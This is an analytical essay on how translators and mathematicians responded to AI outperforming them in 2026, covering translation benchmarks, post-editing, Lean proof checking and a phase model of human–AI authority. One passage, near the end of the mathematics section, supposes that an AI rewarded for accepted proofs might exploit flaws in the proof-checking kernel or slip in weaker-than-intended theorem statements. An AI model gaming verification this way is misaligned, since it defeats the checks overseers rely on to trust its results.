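The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares new systems every year on fresh texts. It usually includes a human translation of them, called the reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the rounds in which annotators marked individual errors and checked where the reference would have ranked among the systems.

| Year | Languages | Place of the human translation | Segments with an error |
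|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

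Where the table gives two places, annotators scored two human translations. A segment is usually a sentence or a short paragraph.

The human translation nearly always came first until 2023, but it never did in 2024. The human translations vary a lot in quality, and the one that came 12th in 2023 had an error in almost nine segments out of ten. Tom Kocmi, who organises the evaluation, told the trade publication Slator that the human translators work under time pressure and get tired, and that claims of human parity are unreliable. A machine that wins has beaten one translator's work on one job, which is easier than beating the best a translator could do.

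The ranking also depends on which qualities the judges score. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machines were more accurate than the human translation but clearly less fluent, the reverse of the usual assumption. Overall, the human translation tied with two leading systems of the time, Dubformer and Claude 3.5.

In the 2026 round, translation from scratch was back in first place. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results from the judges' 0-to-100 scores. Machines had not become worse, but according to WMT (2026), the organisers had changed their instructions to the human translators, and the systems had to follow requests about style and terminology. Many texts came from videos or social media, and the judges watched the video or saw the screenshot. The ranking is rough because human translations were available for only six of the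 sixteen language pairs studied, and judges did not score every system on the same texts.

In the same data, the quality of machine translation depended heavily on the type of text. Kanojia and colleagues' own system, which chose among translations by seven models, scored about the same as people translating from scratch on software text and about the same as human post-editors on news. On spoken material it scored 69, against 83 for translation from scratch. Much of this gap came from poor choices among the models, since the leading systems scored about 24 points higher on the spoken documents where the entry relied on weaker ones. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, averaged 75 on documents with video or screenshots and 89 on plain text.

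Machine translation into less widely used languages can fail more crudely, by producing text in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues first used automatic quality scores to pick the best translation of each document. Of 198 texts that should have been in Kazakh, 54 came out in another language, nearly always Russian. Of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 63 came out in Ukrainian or Russian. Fluent text scored well even when it was in the wrong language, so the researchers had to add a separate check.

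Specialised vocabulary is another weak point. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that, in a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish, models were much worse than human experts at using the terms that experts had prescribed.

Standard tests can now hardly distinguish between the best systems on ordinary texts in major languages. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues therefore collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading models get wrong for *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026). In one English example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for "nurse" that implies a woman, although the nurses must be men. Contributors looked for sentences that the models would mistranslate, so the collection shows what kinds of error remain but not how often clients would encounter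 them.

### How post-editing works

Usually the client or a translation agency first decides whether a machine should draft the text. The *Machine Translation Manifesto* (2022) from AVTE, a European federation of subtitlers and other audiovisual translators, lists questions to ask at this stage. Did a professional writer produce the original? Is it repetitive, like a recipe, or inventive, like a fantasy drama? Has the system been trained on good translations in this field and language pair, or does it have to translate through a third language?

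The machine then translates everything, and the translator's software shows the draft beside the original, one segment at a time. The translator reads both versions of each segment and accepts the draft, changes part of it or writes a new one. A careful translator reads the whole text afterwards to check that names, terms and tone are consistent. Standard material may need few changes. A Danish translator said the machine's sentences were almost usable as they stood for privacy notices and stock phrases from websites.

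Translators can save time by reading the machine's draft first and checking the original only when something seems odd. They will notice clumsy sentences this way but may miss mistranslations that read smoothly.

Better machine drafts don't necessarily make translators proportionally faster. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 study by the software company Memsource and Charles University in Prague, which found a much more complicated relationship between draft quality and editing speed. Some of the work doesn't shrink as drafts improve, because the translator has to read even a correct sentence and compare it with the original before knowing that it is correct.

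Clients often pay translators less for correcting machine output. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators in the spring of 2025. About half (51%) described falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work, and considered these effects more severe than those of earlier machine translation. Agencies often gave freelancers AI drafts to correct at a discount. One client asked a translator to disclose any use of AI and then paid less.

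Translators also lose some control over how they work. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Dam Jensen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 79 members of Denmark's association of certified translators. When asked why they used a tool, one answered, "Because I'm forced to." Some clients forbid machine translation, often to protect confidential texts, so translators may have no say in whether they use a tool.

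Many translators who dislike post-editing jobs are happy to use the same software on their own terms. In a 2022 survey of 446 professionals, summarised by Flanagan and colleagues, about 70% used machine translation. Only 19% of those users mainly post-edited in the traditional way, and the others preferred to consult it for ideas or as they would a dictionary. Experienced translators were less likely to accept post-editing jobs but just as likely to use machine translation for themselves. Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez (2025), in *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, likewise found that translators' worries about the future still centred on post-editing, quality and human control, concerns that long predate the latest AI. Much of the resistance is therefore about who decides when to use the machine and who keeps the money it saves.

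### Gatekeepers, word surgeons and scapegoats

Of the 41 translators Mao and Zheng interviewed, 26 (63.4%) reported little disruption to their professional identity, many of them because they used AI only for routine tasks or had already been post-editing for years. Ten (24.3%) felt that the AI's fluent output had eroded their pride, their standing or the use of their skills. The other five (12.2%) wanted to redefine the profession around skill in using AI.

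The researchers also asked the translators to describe their role before and after they began to use AI. Earlier answers included "cross-cultural mediators", "linguists" and "author representatives". About half kept their old description. Some of the rest now called themselves "gatekeepers", "supervisors", "language engineers" or "word surgeons". Others, more often beginners, chose "word babysitters", "brick carriers" and "scapegoats". The positive and negative names can describe the same job, since gatekeepers and scapegoats are both held responsible for errors that get through.

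The 63.4% probably overstates how well the profession as a whole is coping. Mao and Zheng found their interviewees through LinkedIn, 39 of the 41 were Chinese, and most used AI often. They also ran a survey and analysed 268 responses, but left out 84 people who did not use generative AI, the group most likely to include those who had refused it.

In the survey, translators who knew more about AI were less dissatisfied with their jobs. Mao and Zheng recommend more training partly for this reason, but the causation could run the other way, because people who like a tool tend to learn more about it. The effect is also small. All the variables in their model together explained 8.5% of the variation in AI-related job dissatisfaction and 1.6% of the variation in perceived loss of status.

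European translators gave a more defiant account in interviews for *You Sneak the Human Back in* (Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano, 2026). The study describes four ways that the 110 professionally trained translators interviewed reclaim creative control. They work closely with clients to fit a text to its readers, treat the machine as a partner in writing, and share strategies with colleagues. They also use post-editing, which many dismiss as "scum work", to make interpretive decisions of their own.

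This redefines the translator's skill, and much of the redefinition seems honest. Clients paid translators to adapt texts for other cultures and to revise other people's translations long before neural networks. The claim that writing prompts is part of the skill is newer. But to work this way, a translator needs time and a client who answers questions, and a freelancer who receives isolated segments from an agency may have neither.

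### Who refused, who moved and who left

Some translators have refused to work from machine output. Seven of Mao and Zheng's interviewees prefer to translate from scratch because they think it produces better quality. In a Danish survey that Flanagan and colleagues ran in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, 46% of respondents never switched on the machine translation built into their software, and only 6% used generative AI. By 2025, 43% of independent language professionals used generative AI, according to a European survey that Flanagan and colleagues cite, so some of the early refusal probably came from unfamiliarity.

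Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in early 2026 and classed seven as "traditionals", who prefer dictionaries, pen and paper and their own knowledge of a subject. The seven include all four interviewees aged 65 or over, and most of them translate academic, literary or legal texts. Most had already built their careers in these fields, so their example doesn't show that translators whose work is more exposed to automation can move into them.

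Specialising is nonetheless a popular plan. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Respondents most often mentioned specialisation and further training as ways to sustain their careers. Among Mao and Zheng's interviewees, 18.3% had recast themselves as AI engineers, project managers or "transcreators", who rewrite a text freely for another culture. These studies record plans and job titles but don't show how many people replaced the income they lost.

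Literary work is not necessarily safe either. Chechelnitsky and colleagues cite a British survey of 787 people by the Society of Authors, a trade union whose members include literary translators. Of the translators who responded, 36% had already lost work to AI.

When asked whether AI had made them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% of 197 respondents in Quebec said yes and 17.8% were undecided. Those who said yes may not leave, and some respondents may be close to retirement, since nearly half had worked for at least 21 years. But the survey also missed most of those who had already left, because only current members were invited. Some translators had no choice. Mao and Zheng heard of an internet company that closed its translation department and a state-owned enterprise that gave its translators secretarial work.

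The next generation of translators may have fewer people to learn from. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise students, 13 said AI had made them unwilling to do so, and another 10 said they had become less willing.

Some translators are satisfied, too. In Quebec, slightly more respondents felt positive about AI in their profession than negative, though the largest group (44%) had mixed feelings. Three of Mao and Zheng's most experienced interviewees said AI compensated for their biases, moods and gaps in knowledge. Others called themselves "translators with wings" or "an entire team rolled into one". Respondents in both studies work mainly in widely used languages, for which machine drafts are good. This makes the machine more useful to them but also increases the competition they face from it.

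### How many errors post-editors miss

The translators whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed generally accept AI tools as long as a trained professional uses them and checks the result. Researchers could test how well this protects readers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many post-editors correct, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. There is much less evidence of this kind for translation than for radiology. In a small experiment that the translation scholar Masaru Yamada published in 2019, students corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural drafts than in drafts from older statistical systems. Yamada attributed this to neural systems making errors that look human.

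The 2026 WMT data offer a less direct but more recent comparison. Judges marked every error they found as minor or major, and Kanojia and colleagues calculated the averages.

| Translation | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' machine entry | 1.58 | 0.55 |

Post-edited texts had a third fewer errors overall than translations from scratch, but a fifth more major errors. This pattern would be expected if the machine's polished wording has few minor errors but post-editors miss some of its mistakes in meaning.

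Omissions may be part of the problem. Judges can mark a point between two words, presumably to show that something is missing there. Such marks made up 19.7% of all errors in post-edited texts (roughly 0.16 per segment) and 7.9% in translations from scratch (roughly 0.10 per segment). A sentence that leaves out a condition or an exception can still read well, so a post-editor will discover the gap only by comparing the sentence with the original.

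These figures don't show what share of the machine's errors the post-editors caught, because calculating it would require the drafts they started from. The two kinds of human translation also covered partly different texts and languages, which could explain some of the difference in major errors.

The overall ranking is just as hard to interpret. Post-editing came second if every document counts equally, but eighth, behind six machine systems, if every segment does. By the segment ranking, a client who used the raw output of one of those six systems would have received a better text than the post-edited one, at a fraction of the price. The post-editors did not necessarily make good drafts worse, since they may have started from a weaker system.

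### How the draft shapes the wording

A post-editor who catches every error may still produce a different text from the one they would have written alone. One Danish translator keeps machine translation switched off for fear that its suggestions will influence them. Another feels that it makes the result worse and takes away the creative part of the job, which is why they do the work.

An experiment by Guerberof-Arenas and Toral Ruiz (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, supports them. Professionals translated a short story by Kurt Vonnegut into Catalan and Dutch, partly from scratch and partly by post-editing. Reviewers rated the translations from scratch as the most creative, the post-edited ones second and the raw machine output last. The post-editors improved on the draft but stayed closer to its literal solutions than they would have if they had translated from scratch. The experiment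 used only one story and an older neural system, and a current model might produce a more inventive draft. But translators who used that draft would still all start from much the same phrases, as Go professionals now start from the same corner patterns.

This kind of anchoring matters less in a manual or a contract, because readers want predictable wording. It becomes a problem for oversight when the draft contains the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Translators who read the original first may notice both meanings, while those who start with the draft may look only for confirmation of the one it contains. This is similar to automation bias in radiology, though translators can be misled this way even if they don't trust the machine.

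Software that scores translations automatically is a poor safeguard against such errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that gave human post-editing an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human judges ranked translation from scratch first. The evaluator may give higher scores to polished wording or to wording that resembles a machine's. Either way, a client who relied on it would conclude that anchoring improves quality. Kim and colleagues tested several scoring programs that compare translations with human references, and swapped names in those references. Even the best program scored a translation higher with the corrupted reference than with the correct one in 23% of cases.

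### What careful checking costs the translator

A skilled post-editor could catch more errors by comparing every sentence with the original a second time, but payment per word discourages this. Suppose a translator earns 5 cents a word and post-edits 600 words an hour, or 30 sentences of 20 words, for an hourly income of $30. If a second comparison takes 30 seconds per sentence, the translator finishes only 24 sentences an hour and earns $24. The client gets a more thoroughly checked text for the same price, while the translator earns 20% less an hour.

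The incentive gets worse as the machine improves. If a second check takes τ seconds per sentence, a share *e* of sentences still contains an error, and the check catches an error with probability *c*, the average time spent for each error found is

$$T = \frac{\tau}{e\,c}$$

If a translator spends an extra 30 seconds checking each sentence and catches 80% of errors, and one sentence in 50 contains an error, the translator finds one error for every 31 minutes of extra checking. If the machine improves until only one sentence in 500 is wrong, finding an error takes more than five hours of unpaid work. An error in a dosage or a contract could still do as much damage as before. Clients can also use the improvement to argue for a lower rate per word, and if they get it, the translator has to work faster to keep the same income.

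Deadlines have the same effect even on translators willing to accept the pay cut. If an agency sets a schedule that allows only a glance at most sentences, translators can't compare each one fully with the original and still deliver on time. Lebovitz and colleagues observed hurried breast radiologists dismissing most of the AI's marks. A translator under similar pressure is more likely to accept the machine's draft, because accepting it takes no typing.

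Clients can rarely tell whether a post-editor checked everything or skimmed, because most of them can't read one of the two languages. Paying by the hour for high-risk passages would remove the penalty for checking, but clients would have to trust that the translator had spent the time.

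## Mathematicians in 2026: accepting proofs they do not yet understand

Mathematicians can have another program check an AI's proof, whereas a post-editor has to check a machine translation by comparing every sentence with the original. In 2026 mathematicians began to depend on such programs, because AI was proving theorems faster than people could read the proofs.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. In October it announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, followed in November, and on the 20th Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported it as a claimed proof.

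OpenAI also released 722 papers at once in October, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a complexity theorist's selection, includes a faster way to multiply large matrices and a proof that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour.

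### From "don't believe the hype" to the medallists' declaration

As late as June, the mood was more sceptical. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, advises policymakers "Don't believe the hype", on the grounds that technology companies profit from overstating what their products can do. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote it, spoke of a "competition to the death" between laboratories that were using mathematics to attract investors (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

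This was not quite denial, since the companies did have that incentive and AI could indeed produce convincing arguments that were wrong. But anyone who took the slogan as a forecast was badly prepared for what happened in September.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that large language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. They complain that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

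Solving a famous problem used to require, in most cases, a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. A machine can produce a solution without anyone having understood anything new. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" answers will use up the problems that students learn from and that lead to new ideas.

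The declaration does not reject AI as such, and says it could speed up genuine study. Terence Tao had himself praised AI's potential for research in a video that OpenAI published in May. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration a week later.

### Whether understanding was always the goal

The medallists' description of their work long predates the machines that prompted it. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that "What we are producing is human understanding", a line that Collas (2026) quotes in a discussion of AI. Thurston pointed to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 using a computer to check a huge number of cases. He thought the controversy over that proof arose because people also wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about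 whether it was.

Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to avoid it. He came to think that other mathematicians needed his ways of thinking more than his proofs, and he worked much harder to explain his next big project. The medallists now fear the same effect in many subjects at once, from machines that produce proofs far faster than Thurston did.

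The medallists were already emphasizing understanding before they conceded that AI could solve the problems. In June, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) called the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Peter Scholze, who later signed the September declaration, said much the same in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

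Universities and prize committees honoured mathematicians mostly for proving things first, and Thurston complained that this emphasis on credit for theorems held mathematics back. Some mathematicians liked the emphasis on being first. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

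The medallists restated an old ideal, but making it the basis for jobs and prizes would redefine mathematical skill. Chess had an easier transition because organisers had always paid players for beating other people, whereas mathematicians earned jobs and prizes for the part of their work that AI can now do.

### Rules on credit and explanation

Under the Leiden Declaration, only people can be authors. They must disclose their use of AI, look for the earlier work on which a result depends, and take full responsibility for its correctness. A program can't answer for a mistake, which is why it can't be an author. Not all AI companies follow this rule. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

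A rule about who can be named as an author does not ensure that those people understand the paper. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test authors' understanding for its 2027 meeting. According to its policy document, this is because authors can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. Such authors give poor talks, and a conference exists partly for the talks.

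Each submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must present the work themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but under the STOC instructions they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In principle, they could reject a correct proof of a famous conjecture because its authors can't explain it.

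The committee also limited each author to five papers, but the public STOC list still has 1,665, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. Each of the 99 committee members would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper needed only one reader. Watching all the videos would take 555 to 833 hours.

A video is also an imperfect test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. A job interview is harder to fake. Fortnow reported in his November blog post *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own papers. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones. Presumably the limit exempts older work because a long list of older theorems is still good evidence of what the candidate can do alone.

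### Mathematicians who welcome AI proofs

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Many people wrote its proof, which takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks a "village" of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

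Nguyen's employer sells AI, but the example does show that a field can rely for decades on a theorem whose proof no one person fully understands. But each part of that proof had a human author who understood it and could answer questions, while mathematicians would have to start from nothing with every AI proof. Whether they can keep up depends on how many proofs arrive and whether young mathematicians can still make a career of explaining them.

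Others are hopeful about parts of the change. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told IMA that AI offers "fantastic possibilities" as a research assistant, but called most of what is now happening a "total mess". Tao compared the situation with the early twentieth-century crisis over the foundations of mathematics. The mathematics magazine Plus found his lecture more optimistic than Tsimerman's.

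Tsimerman, who is taking time away from mathematics to work for an AI company, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions, as well as at proofs. He said that some version of today's mathematics will be lost and that "it's ok to grieve that". If he is right, mathematicians won't be able to claim to be the only source of insight. They could still value their own understanding, as chess players value human games, but other people might have less reason to pay for it.

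### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Someone writes the definitions and states the theorem in this language. A person or an AI then supplies the proof, and Lean's kernel, a fairly small part of the program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic.

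A toy example shows how mechanical the steps are. Let *S*(*n*) be the number after *n*, and define addition by two rules: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* + *S*(*b*) = *S*(*a* + *b*). Then

$$2+2 = S(2+1) = S(S(2+0)) = S(S(2)) = 4$$

The first two equalities use the second rule, and the third uses the first rule. The kernel confirms this by matching each line to a rule, which takes no insight. A difficult theorem may require millions of lines, but the kernel checks them in the same way.

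The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*:

$$n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathematicians would soon notice this mistake because they could not prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose somebody had accidentally required *a*, *b* and *c* to be odd. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

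People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses, which can be far less work than reading the proof. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement drew on over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contained the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition so loose that it let in extra groups could still go unnoticed.

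Someone also has to run the check and confirm that the proof contains no gaps or extra assumptions. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it. He refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof, can also have faults, and Lean's developers repaired one in 2026.

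Lean code can also cover less of a paper than it seems to. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

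### The review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

*Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, recounts that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954. Physicists have used it with great success, but mostly through approximations. The prize problem, set out in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, is to construct the theory exactly in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) and to prove that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for any particle in it. OpenAI's proof concerned the construction.

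OpenAI gave its material to five physicists, including Arthur Jaffe and the Nobel laureate David Gross, who chaired the group. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes their task in early November as checking that the Lean definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. They did not first try to follow the whole argument.

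They found a problem of the kind that no kernel can detect. A theorem of this type claims that some object *X* has a list of properties:

$$\exists X:\; P_1(X) \wedge P_2(X) \wedge \dots \wedge P_k(X)$$

If the list leaves out a property that matters, the theorem may be true of objects that are not Yang–Mills theory. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate project, documents an extreme case in its own formal statement, which does so little to tie the quantum theory to Yang–Mills that a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it.

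OpenAI's formal theorem was much closer, but Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that it had been "a bit too weak" to establish that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction depends on.

Mathematicians had meanwhile objected to the secrecy. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the committee was still withholding 1,147 pages in early November. The committee replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed why a short delay was useful, since readers could then get the proof with an account of what it established. But it accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and released everything it still had, marked as unassessed.

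### Why the overseer need not be the better mathematician

Jaffe could help to state the Yang–Mills problem a quarter of a century before OpenAI proved the first part of it, and the mass gap is still open. Knowing exactly what a question means takes expertise, but much less than answering it, and the committee needed only the first kind to judge whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem. The kernel did the rest. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most

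$$P(\text{wrong statement}) + P(\text{faulty check})$$

This sum does not include the proof's length or cleverness. A physicist who has confirmed the statement of a theorem has nothing more to read if its proof doubles in length, whereas a post-editor has twice as many chances to miss an error in a text twice as long.

Mathematicians can check a proof they do not yet understand with a proof assistant's kernel, a program whose rules they do understand, so accepting the proof isn't deference to the machine that wrote it. A grandmaster who plays an engine's move usually has no comparable check. Stronger AI could still make this check less reliable, because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find faults in the kernel or write theorem statements that are weaker than intended in ways that are harder to spot. The kernel also doesn't settle whether a theorem is interesting or who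 deserves credit for it.

Few other fields could copy this, because it requires a question that people can state completely in a formal language and an answer whose every step a simple program can check. Radiologists have no formal definition of when a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, so they have to wait for a biopsy or for the patient's later history. Translators have no formal test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Chess has exact rules, and a program can prove a forced checkmate, but in most positions the engine's choice of move is based on an evaluation, and a full proof would be impossibly long.

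Software comes closest to mathematics, since Lean can also prove that a program meets a written specification. Engineers then face the committee's problem of making sure the specification leaves out nothing important. That is feasible for a sorting program, but much harder for one meant to treat patients safely.

Automatic checking gives mathematicians a way to oversee AI, and it also helps to explain how AI became good enough at mathematics to overtake them. The Leiden Declaration points out that developers can generate vast numbers of problems, check the formal proofs without human help and use the results to train their models.

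## What the cases share and why they differ

Mathematicians conceded within a few months in 2026 that AI could solve major open problems, whereas translators still have good grounds to dispute claims that companies first made in 2018. The table compares the five professions and counts denial only from when there was good evidence that machines were better.

| Profession | How superiority was shown | How long denial lasted | Skill redefined as | Did teams beat the machine alone? | Who has the final say |
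|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A match in 1997, then ratings | Hard to date, since some doubt was still reasonable in 2003 | Beating another person | Yes, until some time between 2014 and 2017 | Engines, on the quality of moves |
| Go | Matches in 2016 and 2017 | Less than a year | Fighting well in the middle of the game | No known tests | Programs, apart from known blind spots |
| Radiology | Tests of single tasks (partial superiority) | No end date, because much of the doubt is justified | Caring for patients and overseeing AI | Not on average for chest X-rays | A physician, except for a few kinds of scan in Europe |
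| Translation | Blind rankings (partial superiority) | No end date, for the same reason | Adapting texts for readers and catching errors | Unclear | The client |
| Mathematics | Proofs of famous open problems in 2026 | A few months at most | Understanding and explaining | No known tests | Proof checkers on validity, mathematicians on meaning |

Members of all five professions have shifted what they call the core of their work towards something the machine doesn't do. Teams of people and machines have a much weaker record. Chess is the only case in which they clearly outperformed machines alone for years, and that advantage lasted two decades at most.

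### Anicker's four phases

Anicker used the history of chess to build a model that other fields can be compared with. It relies on a distinction between weak and strong agency. *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) treats agency as a status that people grant, a kind of licence to act, rather than something built into a system. A machine has weak agency when people find it natural to talk about its goals and opinions, as chess commentators do when they say the computer "thinks" (17 times in Anicker's transcripts) or "wants" something (8 times). Strong agency is the recognised power to judge others' competence. Artists, critics and collectors have it in the art world because they decide who counts as an artist.

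The model has four phases:

1. AI is so inferior that it is hardly any use.
2. People who use AI get better results than people who don't. Chess entered this phase in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers helped players to analyse openings and chaotic positions.
3. AI is stronger overall, but people still know things that improve its results, so the two share strong agency. Anicker calls this "asymmetric complementarity" and dates it in chess from 1997 until the arrival of neural networks.
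4. Human input can no longer improve the result, and AI alone has strong agency. People may keep a role by specialising in something else that the audience values, such as drama and storytelling.

The last phase combines a performance condition and an authority condition, which can be met at different times. Anicker writes that by 2017 human help only made engines worse, but he credits the neural-network engines that came afterwards with ending the third phase. If both statements are right, the older engines had already met the performance condition while grandmasters still had some authority over quiet positions.

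### Where each profession fits

Chess fits the model best because the model comes from chess. Even there, a ChessBase columnist warns that players must direct their engines during preparation rather than simply follow them. This is consistent with Anicker's final phase, which concerns the objective quality of moves. A player preparing for a game wants a move that will trouble a particular opponent, and people can still help find one.

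Go almost skipped the two middle phases, because programs went quickly from being too weak to help professionals to being too strong to need their help. Go also doesn't fully meet the condition for the final phase, since a person who knows about the ring attack could in principle stop KataGo from losing to it, though nobody seems to have tested such a team. A reader commenting on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* says that the programs' great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. If so, a program can be a poor substitute for a human teacher even when players fully accept its judgment of moves.

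Radiology doesn't fit a single phase. In the chest X-ray experiment, the cases best handled by the AI alone resemble the fourth phase, while those best handled by radiologists alone are closer to the first. The phase model therefore fits individual tasks better than whole professions. Strong agency has also stayed largely with physicians, even for tasks on which AI outperforms most of them.

Translation is in the second or third phase, depending on the languages and the type of text. The four phases don't fully fit translation because they divide authority between professionals and machines, while here the client holds much of it. A client who accepts an unedited draft has decided that it is good enough, possibly without being able to read it. Anicker discusses audiences and organisations, but as a separate part of the analysis.

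In 2025 Anicker listed certain branches of mathematics among the fields that machines might take over next. A year later AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so in performance mathematics is now close to the final phase. Authority has shifted to machines much less, because although the proof assistant Lean checks whether a proof is valid, mathematicians still judge whether a theorem says what it should and whether its authors understand it. Making these judgments is strong agency in Anicker's sense, and people still have it even though machines may already do the hardest work better.

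### Five explanations for the differences

Denial should be brief where skill has a clear public score, and the history of chess mostly supports this. Anicker expects the same in stock trading, but not in journalism or software development, where skill is harder to measure. However, a score helps only if people hold the relevant contest. Chess has an excellent rating system, but nobody properly tested centaur teams against unaided engines, so belief in the teams lasted longer than the evidence for them.

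Anicker puts more weight on whether people value the performance or only the product. Chess fans identify with players because they can see that the players care about winning, and nobody believes that an engine cares. The New Atlantis describes the chess world following Carlsen's title match in London while much stronger engines played their own tournaments online. Anicker thinks that art, sport, religion, friendship and love may keep people at their centre for the same reason, and that fields valued for their output will find this much harder. Radiology fits this explanation poorly, because patients want a correct diagnosis rather than a performance, yet radiologists' pay and numbers have grown. Anicker could fairly reply that AI is not yet superior across radiology, but in that case radiology is not yet a test of the prediction.

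Legal control over who may sign reports explains much of the radiologists' position in the United States. The law explains less in European mammography, where software may now report alone but even its maker expects no immediate switch. Caution, habit or a lack of trials can evidently keep people in a job after the law stops requiring them.

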